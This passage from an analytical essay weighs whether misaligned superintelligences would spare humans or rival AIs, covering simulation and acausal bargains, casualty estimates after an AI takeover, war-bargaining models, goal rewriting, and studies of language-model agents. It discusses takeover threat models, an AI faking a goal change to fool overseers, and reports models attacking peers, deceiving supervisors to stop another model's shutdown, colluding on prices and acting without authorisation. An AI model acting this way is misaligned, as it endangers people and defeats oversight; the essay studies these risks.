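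Soares doubts that this would produce the right sort of kindness. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human kindness has many details, which a very different mind would fill in so differently that we wouldn't recognise the result. For example, an AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's wishes would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He also thinks that a similar preference can easily outweigh a tiny one. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the money could instead help them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

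Yudkowsky considers what would happen if a rich agent gave money away on a whim. At $77 a time, Bernard Arnault's fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and he could spend $77 on vastly more things than that. An AI's random generosity would therefore be unlikely to reach Earth. Christiano replies that an AI's interest in humans wouldn't be random, because humans made it and it had dealt with them. This makes an AI more likely to have some preference about humans, but as he acknowledges, it might want them dead.

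### Simulations and distant bargains

An AI that cares nothing for humans might still spare them because it isn't sure its situation is real. In the early stages, it might suspect that its developers are testing it. Christiano suggests that humans who survived elsewhere, with great computing power, could simulate AIs that believe they have conquered their makers and reward those that show mercy.

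Suppose a superintelligence puts the chance that it is in such a simulation at $s$, and expects the reward for mercy to be worth 1% of everything it could otherwise have. Leaving humans free on Earth reduces its expected resources by $1.05\times10^{-8}$ if the world is real, so mercy pays if

$$0.01\,s>(1-s)\times1.05\times10^{-8}$$

which holds when $s$ is above about one in a million.

This is a low threshold, but the calculation leaves out simulators who might reward the opposite choice. A reward inside a simulation also wouldn't matter to an AI that wanted real paperclips, unless the simulators made some outside it too. It may be impossible to fool a superintelligence about whether it is in a simulation. The AI could also delay its decision, keeping people alive until it understood how likely such simulations were, then killing them if the simulations seemed too unlikely. Delay would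 at least protect people during the period when the AI's first factories were most likely to kill them.

Bargains with distant agents don't require deception. An AI that expected to meet aliens might keep people, or scans of their brains, to sell to any aliens who wanted them. Some theorists think agents could also bargain without any contact, which they call acausal trade. Each side predicts what the other would do and carries out its own half of the deal. For example, a human civilisation in another part of the universe might build some of what our AI wants if it predicts that our AI will spare us. In a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere choose, so it might respect others' values in the hope that they respect its own.

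Bostrom has extended this line of thought to powerful beings or civilisations that may already exist, which he calls the cosmic host. Their preferences or agreements may amount to norms, and a new superintelligence could have both moral and selfish reasons to follow them. These norms might help us by protecting young civilisations, or they might give humans no special place.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt takes these possibilities seriously because sparing humans takes so few resources that even a tiny fraction of distant agents could compensate an AI for doing it. But he admits that they might all have better uses for their resources. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell stored brains to aliens, though he says ECL has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it. One of Greenblatt's readers added that kindness in aliens wouldn't be enough, because they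 would have to mind the loss of humans so much that a trillion happy creatures of some other kind would not make up for it.

These arguments are very speculative, and they apply only to an AI that accepts their reasoning. One advantage they have over the argument from rivalry is that they don't require humans to be good at anything.

### How many people might die

Greenblatt's 2025 estimates combine many of these considerations. They cover only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and they define extinction as the death of every human within 300 years. He counts changes to a person's mind as death if the person would consider them as bad as dying.

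He first estimates the risk of deaths from the AIs' industry. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. If they do, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that it isn't enough, because they might be impatient, be racing each other or never get round to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that a small motive exists and is enough. He also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motive, which reduces the risk of failure from 20% to 15%, and some chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly. This leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, before he adds two other causes of death.

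| Cause | Deaths short of certain extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or transform people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5%, on the same condition |

The three chances of extinction add up to about a quarter. In the other three-quarters of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average. The total is therefore

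$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx0.51$$

which he rounds to half of everyone alive.

Greenblatt gives human usefulness almost no weight in this calculation and doesn't mention rivalry. He says AIs might want human allies for a while during a takeover, but the motives he relies on for humans' long-term survival are concern for humans and deals with other powerful agents.

The result is very sensitive to Greenblatt's figure of 85%. The reader who put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15% allowed about 1% for the AI's own preferences, 1% for bargains with surviving humans elsewhere, and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with all the power and no motive to keep humans alive would end up killing everyone. Replacing his 85% with the reader's upper limit of 15% therefore raises the chance of extinction after a takeover from 25% to at least 85%.

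## How a superintelligence would deal with rivals of equal strength

A second superintelligence could win often enough to keep teaching the first something, whereas humans would probably stop being useful opponents early on. On this point, the hopeful argument is stronger for peers than for humans. Premise 4, that a rival's benefits outweigh its dangers, is harder to satisfy with a peer. A peer might hold half of all resources, so a superintelligence would gain far more by removing it than by removing humans. The attempt would also be far riskier, because the peer might win the war.

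### Why equals might bargain

States face a similar problem, because no authority above them enforces their agreements. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War is destructive, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand to roughly the outcome they expect from fighting.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability $p$, and fighting costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. On average, A gets $p-c_A$ from war and B gets $1-p-c_B$. Both prefer peace if A's share $x$ satisfies

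$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

If A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, then war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Both sides would do better with a deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. Such a range always exists if fighting causes losses, the prize can be divided and neither side likes to gamble.

This gives even a superintelligence with no interest in growth a reason to spare a peer. If A and B also valued each other as sparring partners, at 0.05 each, the range of possible bargains would widen to between 0.45 and 0.75, but they could reach a bargain without that.

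Bargains can fail because each side knows its own strength better than the other does. If A and B both felt sure of winning, each would expect 0.9 from war, and no division could satisfy both. They can't easily tell each other the truth, because each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a side that explains how it would win may help the other counter its plan. Superintelligences might do better than states by inspecting each other's code, but knowing an opponent well doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

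Rivals may be able to bargain over supremacy even though there can be only one singleton. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, because the two sides can pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have done for building contracts. A and B could avoid war by holding a lottery that A wins 60% of the time. Powell agrees that such bargains exist, but the loser could still fight, so the main difficulty is making it keep its word.

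### When one side is about to fall behind

Now suppose that B is improving faster, and A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.2 after one period. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so the present period makes up a tenth of the total value and the later ones make up the rest. B can let A have everything for the present period. After that, B will concede at most 0.3, because it could get 0.7 by fighting. Peace therefore gives A at most

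$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.3=0.37$$

War now gives A 0.5, so A attacks. It does so to avoid the peace it would have to accept once B was stronger. Fearon stresses that A may attack for this reason even if it doesn't expect B to attack later.

Both sides lose from this. If B could bind itself to leave A 45% in every later period, A would get 0.505 and B would get 0.495 instead of the 0.3 it expects from war. But once B is strong, it has no reason to keep the promise, and A knows that. A's wish for a living rival could replace the promise only if A valued the rivalry at more than 0.13, or 13% of everything at stake. A would have to value it even more if B exploited the wish by offering A less.

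Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war. Speed matters because a slow shift gives the rising side, B, time to compensate the declining side, A. If A's chance of winning fell by only 0.05 per period, it would take eight periods to reach 0.2, and peace would be possible throughout. In the first period, B would have to give A slightly more than 95% of everything. A could then wait, because it could still get 0.45 by fighting a period later.

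Fast self-improvement removes that time. States usually gain on each other over years or decades, but an AI that found a better algorithm might overtake its peer in weeks and hide the discovery until then. Two AIs that didn't know which of them would improve faster might both fear being A. Premise 2 makes this worse, because the peers of an agent that wants its intelligence to keep growing expect to fall behind.

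An advantage from striking first can also rule out peace. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if A attacks first and $p_s$ its chance if B does. Fearon shows that no division is safe from a surprise attack when

$$p_f-p_s>c_A+c_B$$

Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does. A then needs at least 65% of the total to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 45%. These shares add up to 110%, so no division can satisfy both. Sabotaging a peer's computers without warning might give an advantage of this size. The prospect of many future dealings wouldn't restrain the two sides either, because a side that has lost everything can't retaliate later.

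Even without a coming shift in power or an advantage from surprise, rivals may fight because keeping the peace takes more resources than war. Powell compares the resources needed to deter an enemy forever with those lost in trying to eliminate it. If A and B divide everything 60–40 but each must always use 0.15 of the total on defences, peace leaves them with 0.45 and 0.25, and both would do better to fight. No other division would make peace better for both, because peace leaves 0.7 to share and war leaves 0.8, assuming that the winner no longer needs defences. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because the rivals that would teach a superintelligence most are also the ones it would have to use the most resources to guard against.

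### Promises that a peer can check

B could avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets "compensation" this way. It was an old European practice in which powers that gained territory made concessions to the others. An AI could likewise share its discoveries with its peer or hand over half of its new computers. The two would then remain rivals and improve together, but neither could grow faster than the other allowed. Each would also need a way to detect the other's secret improvements, which would be harder than detecting a new army because a better algorithm is easier to hide.

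Unlike states, an AI can also change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI would often do this if three conditions held.

1. It expects the change to bring more of what it wants now.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

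In the example, B could rewrite its goals so that it would lose more by breaking the agreement than it could gain. A would no longer need to rely on B's good faith, because B would want to keep its word.

Miller and colleagues think such changes violate a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, on which any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal in *every* environment. They accept the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment. Humans can also take some hope from their argument. In a story that opens their paper, an AI that wants only paperclips realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It can't credibly promise to look after them, so it rewrites its goals to care about them, and later about humanity as well. As a result, it no longer wants to overpower everyone by the time it is able to.

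The story depends on people being able to check the AI's goals while they can still switch it off. The AI would serve its original goals better if it could fake the change of goals, perhaps by hiding a program that would restore the old ones years later. After the change, it would no longer want the old goals back, so it would search its own code for such a program, and its partners would worry about one too. Miller and colleagues note that these worries make the change less valuable. Greater intelligence may not help, because it makes an agent better at deceiving as well as at detecting deception.

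### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What happens to the peers | What happens to the rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| One victor | One destroys or disarms the other | It ends |
| Deterrence | Both survive because attacking is too dangerous | It continues, perhaps at the price of slower growth |
| Division of territory | Each keeps to its own region | It fades as they have less to do with each other |
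| Merger | They become one agent with a compromise goal | It ends without killing anyone |

Deterrence seems to be the strongest argument that superintelligences would preserve their rivals. *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) compares it with the balance between nuclear powers and suggests that each superintelligence might stay inconspicuous, gathering only the resources it needs, so that the others have no reason to attack. That might keep the peace, but only because each agent limits its own growth. Agents in hiding also can't learn much from each other. Open rivals would have more reason to improve, but they would have to devote resources to defence, as in Powell's model.

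Two superintelligences would need less trust to divide territory if distance made attacks difficult. If they held different galaxies, they might leave each other alone for millions of years. Both would survive, but their rivalry would do little to help them become more intelligent.

Miller and colleagues describe how an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks could merge their goals. Each rewrites its goals to give half the weight to the other's product, because it expects the alliance to produce more of what it originally wanted. If they also combine their minds and machines, neither remains as a separate agent that could break the agreement, so they no longer need a way to commit to it.

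The compromise goal needs careful design. If it simply added paperclips to thumbtacks, the merged agent would make only whichever used less metal. Suppose instead that it maximises

$$U=P^{0.6}\,T^{0.4}$$

where $P$ is the number of paperclips and $T$ the number of thumbtacks. It will then spend 60% of its resources on paperclips and 40% on thumbtacks, whatever each costs to make. Measured in resources, the original agents get 0.6 and 0.4, against 0.5 and 0.3 from war, and no longer have to defend themselves against each other.

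A merged agent may make further bargains that its founders would have hated. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the alliance meets a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips. The allies adopt its goals to avoid a war, because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips under the goals they have shared since merging. The former paperclip-maker ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by accepting only changes that also served its original goal, but then its partners would have trusted it less.

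Merger is a serious difficulty for the hopeful argument because it is peaceful and may suit both sides better than any other outcome, yet it leaves a single mind without a peer. That mind would have to rely on internal rivals and on problems found in nature. Only an agent that placed a high value on having an independent opponent would turn down an offer to merge.

### One ruling AI or many

A superintelligence will have peers only if no AI gets far enough ahead to stop the others. That depends on the leader's head start and on how fast AIs improve. A three-month lead makes the leader eight times as able as its nearest competitor if ability doubles every month, but only about 1.2 times as able if it doubles every year. Training a new model now takes months and building data centres takes longer, so the slower case seems more likely at first. An AI that could improve itself without training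 a successor might improve much faster.

The leader also has to turn its advantage into control before the others catch up. If it tries sabotage, the outcome depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier. If the leader can't win quickly, its competitors may join forces. An AI with 40% of all the power could beat any one of four others with 15% each, but not all four together. European states contained would-be conquerors through similar alliances. The leader can try to split such a coalition by offering one member a better deal.

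People who expect many AIs to coexist often see an advantage in having more than one chance to build a safe one. If one AI turned out to be dangerous, the others might help humans contain it. Security against takeovers makes coexistence more likely because it stops both dangerous and friendly AIs from disabling their competitors.

Rivals could make humans useful allies to an AI for a while, but a growing number of rivals also gives each AI a reason to attack humans sooner. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of defeating humanity this year and a 20% chance next year, and would then have to compete with the other AIs, each with an equal chance of winning. If there are two AIs this year and five next year, waiting lowers its overall chance of winning from 5% to 4%. It therefore does better to attack this year, even though the attack is more likely to fail.

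### What competition does to goals

Miller and colleagues expect the number and strength of other agents to affect what an AI wants. An AI far more powerful than everyone else can keep its original goals. An AI with a few strong peers will probably adjust its goals somewhat to get better treatment. In what they call a hyper-competitive environment, AIs give up almost everything they originally wanted. They define an environment as hyper-competitive when many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, falling slightly behind is fatal, all the AIs have the same technology, and they don't agree to limit the competition.

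Under those conditions, an AI that spent 10% of its effort on paperclips would lose to one that spent 9% and used the extra 1% to become a more trusted ally or a more convincing enemy. A third could then beat the second by spending 8%, and so on. Miller illustrates this with a story in which a wizard offers to save the 70% of a starving city who injure themselves most. People injure themselves almost to death, although the same number would survive if everyone only scratched themselves.

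The surviving AIs might end up with nearly identical goals, but Miller and colleagues describe an exception. Suppose some AIs are aggressive and others passive, and each dispute is over 4 units. An aggressive AI takes all 4 from a passive one, two passive AIs get 2 each, and two aggressive ones fight and lose 3 each on average. If a fraction $a$ of the population is aggressive, the two types do equally well when

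$$-3a+4(1-a)=2(1-a)$$

This gives $a=0.4$. With more aggressive AIs than that, being passive pays better, so both types persist.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicted that competition would favour agents that want intelligence. Miller and colleagues expect it to favour agents that are good at influencing each other. Their third condition also matters for premise 1. They suggest that all the AIs might have the same technology because science has a limit and everyone has reached it. Agents in such a world would face fiercer rivals than any animal or company ever did, but they might have little left to discover.

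Such competition would eliminate concern for humans, along with anything else that didn't help an AI compete, unless that concern affected how other AIs behaved. Miller and colleagues mention that a superintelligence that expected to meet peers elsewhere in the universe might treat life on Earth well to show them what kind of agent it was. This would give weak creatures some protection even if they were of no use themselves. But the peers might care only about how it treated agents that could fight back, and they would learn little about that from its treatment of us.

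### How language models treat each other

Researchers have begun to observe how AI agents behave toward one another. These agents are language models far below superintelligence, and the results vary greatly by situation.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put pairs of agents in a simulated world with little energy left and no way to find more. An agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. Nobody had told the agents to survive. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while Claude-3.5-Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. GPT-4.1 did neither. When the researchers also told GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%.

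Masumori and Ikegami's description of this as evidence of genuine survival instincts seems too strong. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each model may have had only six trials. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise about 8% of the time even if the extra sentence had no effect. The instructions also listed killing another agent for its energy as a possible action, which may have suggested the idea. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival.

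In markets, agents often avoid fighting. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot in which pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna set prices for competing firms. The competitive price was \$1.47 and the monopoly price was \$1.93. In three of five markets, the firms settled on high prices that suited them both. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly price and the firms earned less than they could have, so high prices alone don't prove clever cooperation.

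The usual explanation of such collusion resembles deterrence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that a firm may pass up a profitable price cut because its competitor could respond with a price war. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that collusion is harder to maintain when one agent has poorer market data, since it can't reliably detect cheating and so can't threaten to punish it. Peace among superintelligences might likewise depend on how well they could monitor each other, and it might harm everyone else, as collusion harms customers.

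Models may even protect each other. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers gave eight models tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. To protect the other model, all eight sometimes disobeyed their instructions, in some cases by deceiving the people in charge. They did so more often for models that had cooperated with them. The computer scientist Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting anyone.

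The models may behave this way because they absorbed human loyalty from their training text, or because they are over-applying their training against causing harm. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, which repeated the experiment, found that the tendency stayed almost equally strong through the later training stages of a small open model, so those stages probably didn't create it. The paper also cites an incident outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents had built a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

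Models trained on human text are weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Their training data includes many stories in which starving people fight and many in which loyal friends refuse to betray each other, and a small change in the instructions may determine which kind of story they continue. A superintelligence might develop from such models and keep some of their habits, but it might also learn mostly from other sources or revise its habits on reflection. The experiments also left out most of what makes a peer dangerous. None of the agents could permanently take over the world by winning, and none had to decide whether to trust an equal that might be far stronger next month.
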